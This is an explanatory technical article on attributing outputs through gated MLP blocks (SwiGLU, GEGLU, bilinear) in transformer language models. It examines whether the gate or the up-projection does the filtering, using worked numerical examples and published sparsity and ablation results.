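# Attributing outputs through gated linear units: whether the gate or the up-projection does the filtering in transformer MLPs

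## The gated MLP block and the question of credit

A gated linear unit (GLU) is a neural-network layer that computes two linear projections of the same input, applies an activation function to one, and multiplies the two results element by element. Most current open language models use one in their feed-forward part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron). Engineers call the activated projection the gate and the other the up-projection. The usual account follows these names, with the gate selecting and the up-projection supplying the content.

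Attribution divides a model's output among the parts of the computation that produced it, such as the words of the prompt or individual neurons. This is difficult when two factors are multiplied, because neither yields anything without the other. Tracing an output back through a gated layer therefore requires deciding how much credit goes through each projection. The answer suggested by the usual account may be wrong for a particular neuron.

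### The residual stream and the plain MLP

A transformer language model turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector called an embedding. It then alternates attention layers, which move information between token positions, with MLP layers, which work on each position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the running vector at each position as a residual stream, the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. A layer reads from the stream by taking a linear projection of it and writes to the stream by adding a vector. That vector stays in the sum unless a later layer adds its negative. An unembedding matrix turns the final vector into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary.

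Because the stream is a sum and the unembedding is linear, each layer's addition contributes a separate term to every logit. Normalization complicates this by rescaling the stream before each layer receives it. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain that the common remedy is to treat the scale factor as a constant. The step is then linear, and its learned weights can be folded into the next matrix. Below, x is the MLP's input after normalization.

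The plain MLP has two matrices with an activation function f between them, often ReLU (which sets negative numbers to zero) or its smoother relative GELU:

y = W_out f(W_in x)

The same equation can be written as a sum over hidden units, or neurons. Each neuron takes the dot product of x with its own input vector w_in, applies f, multiplies its output vector w_out by the result, and adds the product to the residual stream. A single number, w_in·x, therefore determines both whether the neuron is active and how much of w_out it adds, so there is no question of which part of a plain neuron does the filtering.

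### Two readings and one write

The gated block has three matrices. In its commonest form, SwiGLU, the equation is

y = W_down [SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x)]

where ⊙ is element-wise multiplication and SiLU(z) = z × sigmoid(z), a function also known as Swish. GEGLU puts GELU in the place of SiLU, and ReGLU puts ReLU there. For one neuron, with its own vectors w_gate, w_up and w_down, the computation runs:

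- z_g = w_gate·x, and then g = SiLU(z_g)
- z_u = w_up·x
- a = g × z_u
- the neuron adds a × w_down to the residual stream

The first line is the gate branch, with pre-activation z_g and gate value g. The second is the up branch. The neuron's activation is the product a. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of protein language models, follows the same convention, in which a neuron is one entry of the product vector and the block's output is the sum of all the neurons' writes.

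Suppose z_g is 3 and z_u is 2. Then g is about 2.86 and a is about 5.72. If z_u were −2, a would be about −5.72, and the neuron would write the opposite vector at the same strength. A plain ReLU neuron can write its output vector in only one direction. In a gated neuron with a positive gate value, the up branch sets the sign of a, so it helps determine both what the neuron writes and how much.

Filtering controls, for each input, whether and how strongly a gated neuron writes to the residual stream. Suppression is filtering in which one branch brings the write close to zero on an input where the other branch alone would have made it large. It is easy to confuse with depletion, in which a neuron writes the negative of a direction already in the stream. A depleting neuron has to be active, whereas a suppressed neuron writes almost nothing. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of depletion in MLP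 neurons whose input and output weights point in nearly opposite directions, and suggested that such neurons may clear space for later layers.

### From sigmoid gates to SwiGLU

Dauphin, Fan and colleagues introduced the GLU in *Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks* (2016), for a model built from convolutions, which combine a fixed window of neighbouring words. Their layer multiplied a linear projection by the sigmoid of a second one. A sigmoid lies between 0 and 1, so this gate could only let through a fraction of what the linear side supplied. They wrote that the gates "control the information passed on in the hierarchy" and let the model select the words or features relevant to the next word. The usual account fits this original layer well. They also wanted the linear side to give gradients a path through many layers on which no activation function shrinks them.

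They also tested how much the sigmoid mattered. On the Google Billion Word benchmark, a purely linear stack reached a perplexity of 115 (perplexity measures prediction error, and lower is better). A bilinear layer, which multiplies two linear projections with no activation on either, reached 61, and the sigmoid gate lowered perplexity by about 20 more.

Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, applied gated linear units to the transformer's MLP and tried other activations, including SwiGLU and GEGLU. Since a gated block has three matrices instead of two, he cut the hidden width by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048, to keep parameters and computation equal. After 524,288 training steps, the log-perplexity on held-out text was 1.677 for ReLU, 1.663 for the sigmoid GLU, 1.648 for the bilinear layer, 1.636 for SwiGLU and 1.633 for GEGLU. The bilinear layer, which has no gate in the usual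 sense, beat the sigmoid GLU and achieved about two-thirds of the gain from ReLU to GEGLU, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from the multiplication itself. These are single full-length runs, though the gap between the bilinear layer and the sigmoid GLU is larger than the spread Shazeer measured across repeated shorter runs.

Shazeer offered no explanation for the success of gated blocks and credited "divine benevolence". In *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) still call the reasons unclear, but propose an explanation based on optimization. In an idealized two-layer network, the extra linear factor improves the conditioning of the matrix that governs gradient descent, so training error falls faster. In their experiments, the gap between training and test error hardly changed. This argument doesn't involve selection, so if it is right, the success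 of gated blocks is poor evidence that gates select.

Many language models now use gated MLPs. *Prox* (2026), a paper on skipping unneeded neurons, calls SwiGLU the most widely adopted variant and lists Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral among the models that use it. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) says Google's T5-v1.1 and Gemma models use GEGLU, and *AssameseLM-E2B* (2026), which adapts the newer Gemma 4 E2B to Assamese, says that model uses GEGLU too.

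Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many parallel MLPs. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 128 experts for the larger model, four of them active per token, with SwiGLU inside the experts. The router chooses whole experts, while the gate inside an expert acts on single neurons. The credit question here concerns only the gate. The same card describes its SwiGLU as "unconventional", with clamping (hard limits on values) and a residual connection. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) also uses clamping, which keeps the linear side between −10 and 10 and caps the gate side at 10. Attribution through such models has to start from the formula in their code, because the textbook equation only approximates it.

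Nvidia's Nemotron models are an exception. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) describes Nemotron-H's MLPs as plain, with a squared ReLU activation, and *Training nGPT* (2026) adopted the same activation from Nemotron-3 for comparability. Switching back to SwiGLU in the nGPT experiments improved training loss by up to 1% but made the model run up to 5% slower.

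### What the names do and do not settle

"Gate" and "up" are names from code. *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024) calls the matrices Gate-Proj and Up-Proj. ONNX's *SwiGLU*, an operator definition for exchanging models between software packages, maps Llama's gate_proj and up_proj to a "gate" and a "linear (value) input". *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) uses the term "value branch". Readers have to check in each paper which side has the activation, because even the letters for the two matrices are sometimes swapped.

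| Source | Side with the activation | Linear side |
|---|---|---|
| Dauphin and colleagues | V | W |
| Shazeer | W | V |
| Lyu and colleagues | W | P |
| *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* | Gate-Proj | Up-Proj |
| ONNX | gate | linear (value) input |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | gate component | linear component |
| *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* | gate | value branch |

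Calling one branch the gate does not show that it does the filtering. In a bilinear layer, swapping the two input matrices leaves every output unchanged, so nothing about the layer distinguishes one as the gate. In SwiGLU, only the SiLU breaks this symmetry. Both branches still read the same x, vary from input to input, and multiply each other, so either can learn to respond selectively. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* compares SwiGLU with a gate that does not keep growing for large positive inputs. The two models reached similar losses but used their gates differently, so a model's good performance does not establish what role its gate plays.

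### How attribution works

Every method below explains a quantity, usually the dot product of the residual stream with a target direction t. For the logit of one token, t is that token's column of the unembedding matrix. To explain why one token has a higher logit than another, we set t to the difference between their columns.

A neuron's direct score is the dot product of its write with the target t, which equals a × λ, where λ = w_down·t. If λ is 0.25 in the earlier example, the score is 5.72 × 0.25, or about 1.43. Ferrando and colleagues call this direct logit attribution. It leaves out the neuron's indirect effects through later layers that use its write.

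Gradient times input multiplies each input by the derivative of the output with respect to it, which gives a first-order estimate of the input's importance. The method takes little compute but can fail where the function is flat, because the derivative there is small even if the input was decisive. Integrated gradients addresses this by averaging the derivative along a straight path from a baseline, or reference state, to the actual input.

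Ablation replaces a component's value with a reference value and measures how the output changes. The reference can be zero, the component's average over many inputs, its value on another input, or its value on a noisy copy of the same input. The choice matters because ablation measures a contribution relative to the reference, and because zeros or noise can push a model into states that ordinary text never produces.

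Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from a run on a second, chosen input. One can copy a value from the second run into the first to see what behaviour is lost, or from the first into the second to see what is restored. The result explains a contrast between the two inputs. A small effect does not prove that a component plays a small role, since later components sometimes compensate for the change (self-repair).

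Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards from the output score, dividing each unit's score among its inputs by a fixed rule. Different operations need different rules. At a gated neuron, the rule must determine the credit split, meaning how much of the neuron's score goes back through the gate branch and how much through the up branch.

Conservation requires that the shares assigned to a unit's inputs add up to the unit's own score, so that the total stays constant from layer to layer. Many different splits satisfy it. A score of 1.43 could be divided between the two factors as 1.43 and 0, 0 and 1.43, equal halves, or even 10 and −8.57. Ablating the factors separately violates conservation, because setting either g or z_u to zero removes the whole 1.43, and the two effects add up to twice the score.

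Faithfulness is the degree to which an attribution's ranking predicts how the output changes when one removes the highest-ranked items, or keeps only those. Ferrando and colleagues report that popular attribution methods often disagree, and cite a proof that integrated gradients can be unreliable at predicting how a model would behave on altered inputs. Faithfulness therefore has to be tested by experiment, even when a method has an elegant derivation.

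### Three questions in one

The question of which branch filters combines three questions that need different evidence. One is which branch can shut off a neuron. We can answer it from the block's equation, without looking at any inputs. A product is near zero when either factor is, so both branches can shut off the neuron, though not equally well, because of the shape of SiLU.

Another question is which branch's variation explains a given output. Answering it requires data from at least two inputs, so that they can be compared. On an input A, the neuron from before has z_g at 3, z_u at 2 and a score of 1.43. On an input B, z_g is still 3 but z_u is 0.1, and the score falls to about 0.07. The gate could have shut off the neuron, but its value did not change between A and B, so the up branch did all the filtering. On an input C, the same neuron, with the same weights, has z_u at 2 as in A,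 but z_g is −6. The gate value is then about −0.015 and the score is again close to zero, but between A and C the gate is responsible, which matches the usual account.

Which branch an attribution rule should credit depends on what the attribution is for. Suppose an attention head in an earlier layer writes the part of the residual stream that keeps z_g at 3, and writes it equally on A and B. The head should get no credit for the difference between the model's outputs on A and B, because it did the same thing both times. But it should get substantial credit for the output on A itself, because without it the gate value and the neuron's value of 1.43 would both collapse. A rule that sends all the credit through the up branch therefore helps explain why the outputs differ, but misleads about what the output on A depends on.

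## How each branch can silence a single neuron

In the up branch, z_u can take any value, and the neuron's write is proportional to it. The gate branch's effect depends on the shape of SiLU, which makes the two branches unequal, though less so than one might expect from their names.

### The shape of SiLU

Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya (2017), in *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed SiLU(z), the product of z and its sigmoid, for networks that learn to play Tetris and Atari games. For large positive z, the sigmoid is almost 1, so SiLU(z) is close to z. For very negative z, the sigmoid shrinks faster than |z| grows, so SiLU(z) approaches zero from below. Its minimum is about −0.28, near z = −1.28. SiLU(z) is negative for every negative z (*Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations*, 2026) and positive for every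 positive z, so it equals zero only at z = 0.

| z | sigmoid(z), the gate of 2016 | SiLU(z), the gate in SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.02 | −0.07 |
| −1.28 | 0.22 | −0.28 |
| −1 | 0.27 | −0.27 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 1.76 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 3.93 |

When z rises from 2 to 4, the sigmoid gate hardly changes, because it was already letting most of the linear side through. SiLU more than doubles. Written out in full, the activation of a SwiGLU neuron has three factors:

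a = sigmoid(z_g) × z_g × z_u

The sigmoid is the gate that Dauphin and colleagues used, and the other two factors form a bilinear neuron. The gate projection's output therefore enters twice, once to open or close the neuron and once to scale what it writes. A write may be large because of the gate branch as much as the up branch, so the usual account, in which the gate selects and the up-projection supplies content, fails for an open neuron.

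Trained models depend on this scaling. In *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, capping the large positive gate values of trained SwiGLU models raised validation loss by 0.03 at 9 million parameters and by 0.12 at 30 million. Removing the positive tail raised it by 0.40 and 0.96, respectively. Models trained without that tail did about as well as standard SwiGLU models, so the dependence must come from training. It has been shown only in very small models.

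### One open state and two silent ones

A new set of numbers replaces the earlier inputs A, B and C. It describes one neuron in three states, with λ = 0.5 throughout.

| State | z_g | z_u | Gate value g | Activation a | Score a × λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, open | 2 | 3 | 1.76 | 5.28 | 2.64 |
| B, shut by the gate | −4 | 3 | −0.07 | −0.22 | −0.11 |
| C, emptied by the up branch | 2 | 0.1 | 1.76 | 0.18 | 0.09 |

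In B the up branch has the same value as in A, but the negative gate pre-activation removes nearly all of the write. In C the gate is as open as in A, but the up branch's value is close to zero. The write is suppressed in both cases, and the scores alone, −0.11 and 0.09, don't show which branch was responsible.

The neuron's silence is less sensitive to a disturbance in state B, where the gate causes it, than in state C, where the up-projection does. If an earlier layer's write adds 1 to z_g in state B, the score moves from −0.11 to −0.21, and the neuron stays nearly silent. If it adds 1 to z_u in state C, the score jumps from 0.09 to 0.97. This is because SiLU is nearly flat at −4, while the up branch is linear, so its slope does not shrink near zero.

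### How much of the input space each branch can silence

The gated blocks in the equations above have no bias terms, so z_g is zero on a flat boundary through the origin of the input space and negative on exactly half the space. The up branch also has such a boundary, but it silences the neuron only on the boundary and in a thin band around it. Farther out on the negative side, z_u is large in magnitude again and the neuron writes the opposite vector. The gate's ability to silence a neuron over a wide region, which the linear up branch lacks, seems to be the best formal argument for the usual account.

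The region's width depends on how much leakage still counts as silence. The table starts from state A and changes one branch at a time.

| Largest score that counts as silent, in either direction | Gate pre-activations that achieve it, with z_u = 3 | Up values that achieve it, with z_g = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | everything below 0.46 | −0.48 to 0.48 |
| 0.15 | everything below −3.54, and −0.23 to 0.18 | −0.17 to 0.17 |

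With the looser limit, about 16% of the score in A, every negative gate pre-activation silences the neuron. With the stricter limit, pre-activations in the dip around −1.28 no longer do, so the pre-activation has to be either strongly negative or close to zero. The leak also grows with the up-projection value z_u. If the gate value is −0.28, the product is −0.84 when z_u is 3 but −2.8 when z_u is 10. A ReLU gate would output exactly zero for every negative pre-activation.

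Although the gate is negative for half of the possible inputs, a trained gate may be negative far more or far less often on real text, and we can only find out how often by measuring it. Similarly, if w_up responds to something rare, z_u can fall in its narrow band on most tokens. The up branch will then silence the neuron often, even though the band covers only a small part of the input space.

### Which branch sets the sign

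The activation a has the same sign as z_u when the gate is open, but a negative gate value reverses it. With z_g at −1 and z_u at 3, g is −0.27 and the score is −0.40, even though the up branch is as positive as in state A. At the same z_g, the 2016 sigmoid gate would also have passed 27% of z_u, but without changing its sign.

| | z_u positive | z_u negative |
|---|---|---|
| z_g positive | positive activation, any size | negative activation, any size |
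| z_g negative | negative activation, at most 0.28 × z_u in size | positive activation, at most 0.28 × z_u in size |

A neuron can behave quite differently in the four cases. Gerstner and Schütze (2026) therefore built GLUScope, a tool that shows text examples for each combination of signs and how often that combination occurs.

The bottom row matters in at least some trained neurons. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) describes a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B, an open language model. Its output vector points away from the token "again", so a positive activation makes "again" less likely. On the word "once", where "again" is a plausible continuation, the gate pre-activation is slightly negative and the up branch is positive. Their product is negative, which reverses the output vector's effect and makes "again"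 more likely. Treating the gate as a ReLU would have recorded this neuron as off. Gerstner and Schütze selected this single case for being interpretable and did not test it by ablation.

Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, provide causal evidence from Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B. They ranked neurons by how far the distribution of their gate pre-activations departs from a bell curve. They then set negative pre-activations to zero in the top-ranked neurons, which also makes the gate value zero, and left positive ones unchanged. This doubled perplexity in Llama and Mistral when applied to the top 2% of neurons, and in Qwen when applied to the top 5%. Doing the same to randomly chosen neurons had far less effect. Matching the damage from the top 1% took roughly 20% of the lowest-ranked neurons in Qwen and 50% in Mistral. Treating a negative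 gate as shut is therefore a tolerable approximation for most neurons, but the models depend on the negative gate values of a small group, even though those values never fall below −0.28.

### What the sign and size of the up branch mean

The sign of z_u has no meaning by itself. Reversing the signs of both w_up and w_down for one neuron leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. On every input, z_u and a change sign, but the neuron now adds (−a) × (−w_down), which equals a × w_down. State A could equally have z_u = −3 and λ = −0.5, for the same score of 2.64. Because of this symmetry, Gerstner and Schütze ignore whether w_gate and w_down point in similar or opposite directions when they classify neurons, which leaves them with six classes. For attribution, the sign of λ is needed as well as the sign of z_u to tell whether the up branch made the neuron support the output.

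The same holds for size. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) states the general rule that multiplying a neuron's w_up by any nonzero number and dividing its w_down by the same number leaves the block's output unchanged. The sign flip is the case where that number is −1. With a factor of 10, state C would have z_u = 1 and λ = 0.05. The score would still be 0.09, but nobody looking at z_u alone would say the up branch was near zero. A value of z_u is small only relative to the same neuron's values on other inputs, so no single threshold for "near zero" can work for a whole layer. Ranking neurons by |a| has the same problem, and multiplying a by λ fixes it.

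*Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) shows that rescaling also changes the gradients for the two sets of weights: one shrinks by the same factor as the other grows. A measure of importance based on the size of the up-projection's weight gradient would therefore differ between two models that compute the same function.

Unlike rescaling the up branch, rescaling the gate pre-activation z_g cannot be undone by adjusting w_down. Doubling z_g from 2 to 4 takes g from 1.76 to 3.93, which is more than double, so halving w_down would not restore the original output. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) makes this point for the gate matrix as a whole. A gate pre-activation of −4 therefore has the same meaning in every SwiGLU neuron of every model, namely a sigmoid factor of about 0.018. Gate pre-activations can be meaningfully compared across neurons, and so can counts of how many are negative,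 while the same count for the up branch would depend on an arbitrary choice of sign.

### The half in which the branches are interchangeable

A short derivation shows how much of a SwiGLU neuron treats its two branches alike. The sigmoid is a shifted and rescaled hyperbolic tangent, a function that runs from −1 to 1:

sigmoid(z) = 1/2 + (1/2) tanh(z/2)

Multiplying both sides by z gives

SiLU(z) = z/2 + (z/2) tanh(z/2)

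and multiplying by the up branch gives the neuron's activation:

a = z_g z_u / 2 + (z_g z_u / 2) tanh(z_g / 2)

The first term is half of the product z_g z_u, so swapping z_g and z_u leaves it unchanged, as in a bilinear layer. The branches differ only in the second term, through the factor tanh(z_g/2). When z_g is large and positive, the tanh is close to 1 and the two terms add up to nearly the whole product. When z_g is near zero, the tanh is also near zero, which leaves about half the product. When z_g is very negative, the tanh is close to −1 and the terms nearly cancel.

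| State | Score from the plain half | Score from the tanh half | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.50 | 1.14 | 2.64 |
| B | −3.00 | 2.89 | −0.11 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

In C, the up branch silences the neuron because z_u is small and is a factor in both terms, so both are small. In B, both terms are larger than anything in the open state, but the gate silences the neuron by offsetting the product with a nearly equal term of opposite sign.

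Which reading goes through SiLU matters little when both are strongly positive, but a great deal when they have opposite signs. In state A, where z_g = 2 and z_u = 3, swapping the readings would raise the score from 2.64 to 2.86. In C, it would lower the score from 0.09 to 0.05. In B, where the readings have opposite signs, it would turn a nearly silent neuron into one with a score of −5.72.

Breslow (2026) proves in *Gated MLPs as Symmetry-Broken Rank-1 Bilinear Attention* that exchanging the branches leaves every output unchanged only if f(z_g) × z_u always equals f(z_u) × z_g, where f is the activation function. Dividing both sides by z_g × z_u shows that f(z)/z must be the same for all nonzero z, so f must be linear. SiLU, GELU and ReLU all fail this condition. The argument is algebraic, and Breslow offers it as a way of interpreting the block and reports no experiments.

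Other activations split the same way as SiLU. *Learning a Single Neuron for Non-monotonic Activation Functions* (2022) describes a family of activations, including SiLU and GELU, that have the form z × φ(z), where φ(z) + φ(−z) = 1. Any such function equals z/2 plus a part that is the same for z and −z, so a GEGLU neuron contains the same z_g z_u / 2 term as a SwiGLU neuron. For ReLU, the second part is |z|/2. The sigmoid GLU of 2016 splits differently, into z_u/2 and (z_u/2) tanh(z_g/2). Its first term depends only on the up branch, so "content" is a fair name for the linear side of that layer but a less accurate one in SwiGLU.

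The plain half can also be isolated in a trained block using only the block's inputs and outputs. Negating the input vector x changes the sign of both z_g and z_u, so their product stays the same, while the tanh half changes sign. The average of the block's outputs for x and −x is therefore the sum of all its neurons' plain halves. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* uses this to recover weights. *Transformers trained on proteins can learn to attend to Euclidean distance* (2025) proves that in the special case where both branches read the same number x, the outputs for x and −x add up to x².

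### Bilinear MLPs, the case with no gate

Removing SiLU leaves a bilinear layer, where the whole activation is z_g z_u. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, trained such models and analysed them from their weights. A bilinear neuron's activation can be written with a matrix M:

a = xᵀ M x, where M = w_gate w_upᵀ

Each entry of M gives the weight of the product of two input coordinates. Since x multiplies M on both sides, M and its transpose give the same result, and only their average affects the output. The two branches are interchangeable in that average, (w_gate w_upᵀ + w_up w_gateᵀ)/2, so any attribution rule that favours one does so only because of how the matrices were named.

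The symmetric matrix has another use. For a chosen output direction, Pearce and colleagues add up the matrices of all the neurons, weighted by how much each neuron writes in that direction, and find the eigenvectors of the sum. The layer's score for that direction is then a weighted sum of squares, with one square for each eigenvector's dot product with x. A single neuron shows the idea:

z_g z_u = (z_g + z_u)²/4 − (z_g − z_u)²/4

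In state A this is 25/4 − 1/4, or 6. Written this way, the neuron's output depends on the two readings only through their sum and difference.

A bilinear layer has no activation function, but it can still filter its inputs. In a six-layer model trained on simple stories, Pearce and colleagues found a small circuit that reverses sentiment after words such as "not". One of its output features promotes positive words and becomes active when a negation feature and a negative-sentiment feature are present together. Either input feature alone has almost no effect. Two eigenvectors, with eigenvalues of 0.62 and −0.66, account for most of this behavior. A sentiment feature by itself activates both equally, so their contributions cancel, while adding a negation feature makes the positive contribution larger than the negative one. An approximation from these two eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66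 with the feature's actual activation. The circuit is a hand-picked example from a small model.

In language-modelling comparisons, these bilinear models, which lack a gate, reached the same loss as SwiGLU models for equal training time and a marginally worse loss for equal data. However, a bilinear neuron cannot keep its activation near zero over half the input space. With the readings of state B, its score would be −6, and two strongly negative readings would produce a large positive activation.

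This limits what the eigenvector method can explain in a SwiGLU model. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (2025) extends the method to ordinary MLPs by first approximating them with quadratic functions. A SwiGLU block's plain half is already quadratic, so the decomposition applies to it exactly. But the plain half alone gives the neuron in state B a score of −3, and its actual score is −0.11. The tanh half adds the other 2.89, which no eigenvectors of the plain half can account for.

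## What gates do in trained models

Finding out what a trained gate does requires running the model on real text, because the equation of a gated neuron shows only what the gate could do. The first step is to record z_g for every neuron and token and compute the share of negative values in each layer. This share can be compared across SwiGLU models, but it does not by itself measure suppression.

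### Counting suppressed writes

Suppression also requires a z_u large enough to matter. On a token where z_g is −4 and z_u is close to zero, the gate is shut, but the output would be close to zero even if the gate were open. It is more useful to count the tokens on which the gate is shut and |z_u| is large for that neuron, say above its average over the text. These tokens resemble state B above, while tokens with an open gate and an unusually small |z_u| resemble state C.

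Some overlap will occur by chance. Suppose a neuron's gate is shut on 80% of tokens and its |z_u| is large on 10%. If the branches were unrelated, both conditions would hold on 8% of tokens. An overlap near 10% would mean the gate shuts almost every time the up branch is large, as expected if it suppresses selectively. An overlap of 2% would mean the branches mostly respond to the same tokens, and the gate is usually shut when there is little to suppress.

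In a mixture of experts, the count should include only the tokens that the router sends to the expert, and the router also affects the result. Li, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Adaptive SwiGLU for Mixture-of-Experts*, trained seven 8-layer models and compared the direction of each expert's router vector with those of its gate vectors. In two representative layers, the average cosine similarity peaked at between 0.2 and 0.4 within a few hundred steps, then weakened, and in one of the layers it turned negative. A token with a high router score gets a higher z_g if the gate vector points partly along the router vector, and a lower one if it points partly the other way. Some of what looks like selection by a gate may therefore repeat a choice the router has already made.

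### Skipping neurons with small gate values

Much of the published data on trained gates comes from attempts to make models faster. A neuron whose gate value is near zero usually adds little to the layer's output, so a program can compute the gate branch first and skip the rest of the neuron. *CATS* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to Mistral-7B and Llama 2 7B. Its method, contextually aware thresholding for sparsity, collects gate values on 500 text samples and finds the magnitude below which a chosen percentage of them fall. It then sets to zero every gate value whose magnitude is below this threshold. The table gives average accuracy on eight benchmarks without retraining.

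| Gate values set to zero | Mistral-7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 68.9% | 64.3% |
| 70% | 67.1% | 61.4% |
| 90% | 43.7% | 47.6% |

Removing the smaller half of these models' gate values lowers their average accuracy only a little, but keeping only the largest tenth lowers it a lot. The effect varies by task. With half the values removed, Llama's accuracy stayed at 57% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a passage, but fell from 78% to 73% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

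Small gate values can come from either positive or negative pre-activations. Lee and colleagues put the threshold for 70% sparsity at about 0.15. With SiLU, gate values smaller than this in magnitude come from pre-activations between about −0.37 and 0.27 or below about −2.9. A pre-activation of −1.28 gives a gate value of −0.28, whose magnitude is above the threshold. The result therefore does not establish what share of pre-activations are negative, though it implies that no more than about 30% exceed 0.27.

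With a ReLU gate, the two counts would be equal, since ReLU outputs zero for every negative input. Lee and colleagues compared their method, CATS, with ReLUfication, which replaces a trained model's SiLU with ReLU. Without retraining, ReLUfication reduced average accuracy to 32% for Mistral and 35% for Llama, lower than with CATS at 90% sparsity. They describe the two methods as equally sparse at that level, which would mean that about 90% of gate pre-activations were below zero. But this is a single figure, not broken down by layer, and it comes from models that the replacement had already damaged.

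The damage also doesn't prove that the models needed their negative gate values, because ReLU enlarges small positive values too. At z_g = 0.5, for example, SiLU gives 0.31 and ReLU gives 0.5. The experiment by Kong and colleagues described above is a better test of this because it set negative pre-activations to zero and left positive ones unchanged.

*Sensitivity-Aware Thresholding and Token Routing for Activation Sparsification in Large Language Models* (2026), a successor to CATS, changes how to choose the threshold. It points out that a percentile ignores the damage done by removing particular neurons. Its method tries a range of gate thresholds on sample text, measures how much each distorts the block's output, and uses those measurements to choose one. The method still masks neurons based on the size of their gate values, but a neuron with a small gate value can still matter if its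 z_u or its output vector is large.

### Ranking neurons by gate, up-projection or product

Setting g, z_u or a to zero removes exactly the same write, so we can rank neurons by the size of each and remove the lowest to learn which of the three best identifies the neurons a model can do without. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, made this comparison in 13 pretrained models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. For each token and layer, they kept just enough of a vector's largest entries to make up a set fraction of its summed magnitude, and zeroed the rest. By varying the fraction, they found the highest share of zeros at which a model kept 99% of its average accuracy on nine benchmarks.

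| Pretrained model | Zeros when ranked by gate value g | Ranked by up-projection z_u | Ranked by product a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 23% | 33% | 50% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 53% | 42% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28% | 31% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37% | 43% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 40% | 52% | 66% |
| Average of all 13 | 33% | 39% | 59% |

Ranking by z_u allowed more zeros than ranking by g in 11 of the 13 models. Gemma 3 12B was a tie, and Gemma 3 27B was the only clear exception. Ranking by z_u also allowed more zeros in 10 of the 13 instruction-tuned versions. The models come from only three families, so these are not 13 independent results, but they don't support the idea that small gate values are a better sign of an unneeded neuron than small up values.

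Ranking by the product a allows 59% zeros on average, compared with 33% for ranking by the gate value g. These figures would be about equal if the up branch supplied content of roughly constant size and the gate did all the filtering, because both rankings would then pick out nearly the same neurons. The neuron in states B and C shows how the difference can arise. A threshold of 0.15 on the gate value removes it in B, where g is −0.07, but keeps it in C, where g is 1.76. The same threshold on z_u removes it in C and keeps it in B. A threshold of 0.25 on the product removes it in both.

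Part of the gap may come from fixed differences between neurons rather than from filtering. Some neurons may have a small z_u on every token because their w_up has a small norm, and a ranking by z_u or a will tend to remove them every time. Comparing each neuron with its own average would separate these differences from filtering. Both rankings also depend on the arbitrary scale of w_up described earlier.

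The figures look lower than those from CATS, mainly because the standard is stricter. In CATS, with half of the gate values removed, Mistral-7B kept 98.5% of its accuracy and Llama 2 7B kept 97.6%, so neither would have met the 99% requirement. Szatkowski and colleagues suggest that gate-based removal may outperform the alternatives in models above about 30 billion parameters. The Gemma results are consistent with this, but in Qwen2.5 32B the gate ranking allowed 40% zeros, compared with 52% for z_u and 54% for the block's input x.

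They also found that the share that can be set to zero depends on the task. In LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model that generates text by filling in masked tokens over several steps, ranking by the product allowed 51% zeros on WinoGrande and 83% on PIQA, two tests of commonsense reasoning. Gate statistics collected on general text may therefore be misleading for attributing the output of a particular prompt.

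### Gates that carry size

*CATS* is about small gate values. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* is about large ones, and compares SwiGLU with MemGLU, a block whose gate closes again when its pre-activation becomes large. In place of SiLU, MemGLU uses

c × tanh(z) × sech(z)

where sech(z) = 1/cosh(z) and c is a constant. The function peaks at c/2 when z is about 0.88 and then falls towards zero. The experimenters set c so that the two kinds of gate had the same typical size (root mean square) at the start of training, which gave 0.60 for the smaller models and 0.70 for the larger ones.

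| z_g | SiLU | MemGLU, c = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| −0.88 | −0.26 | −0.35 |
| 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 1.76 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 3.93 | 0.03 |

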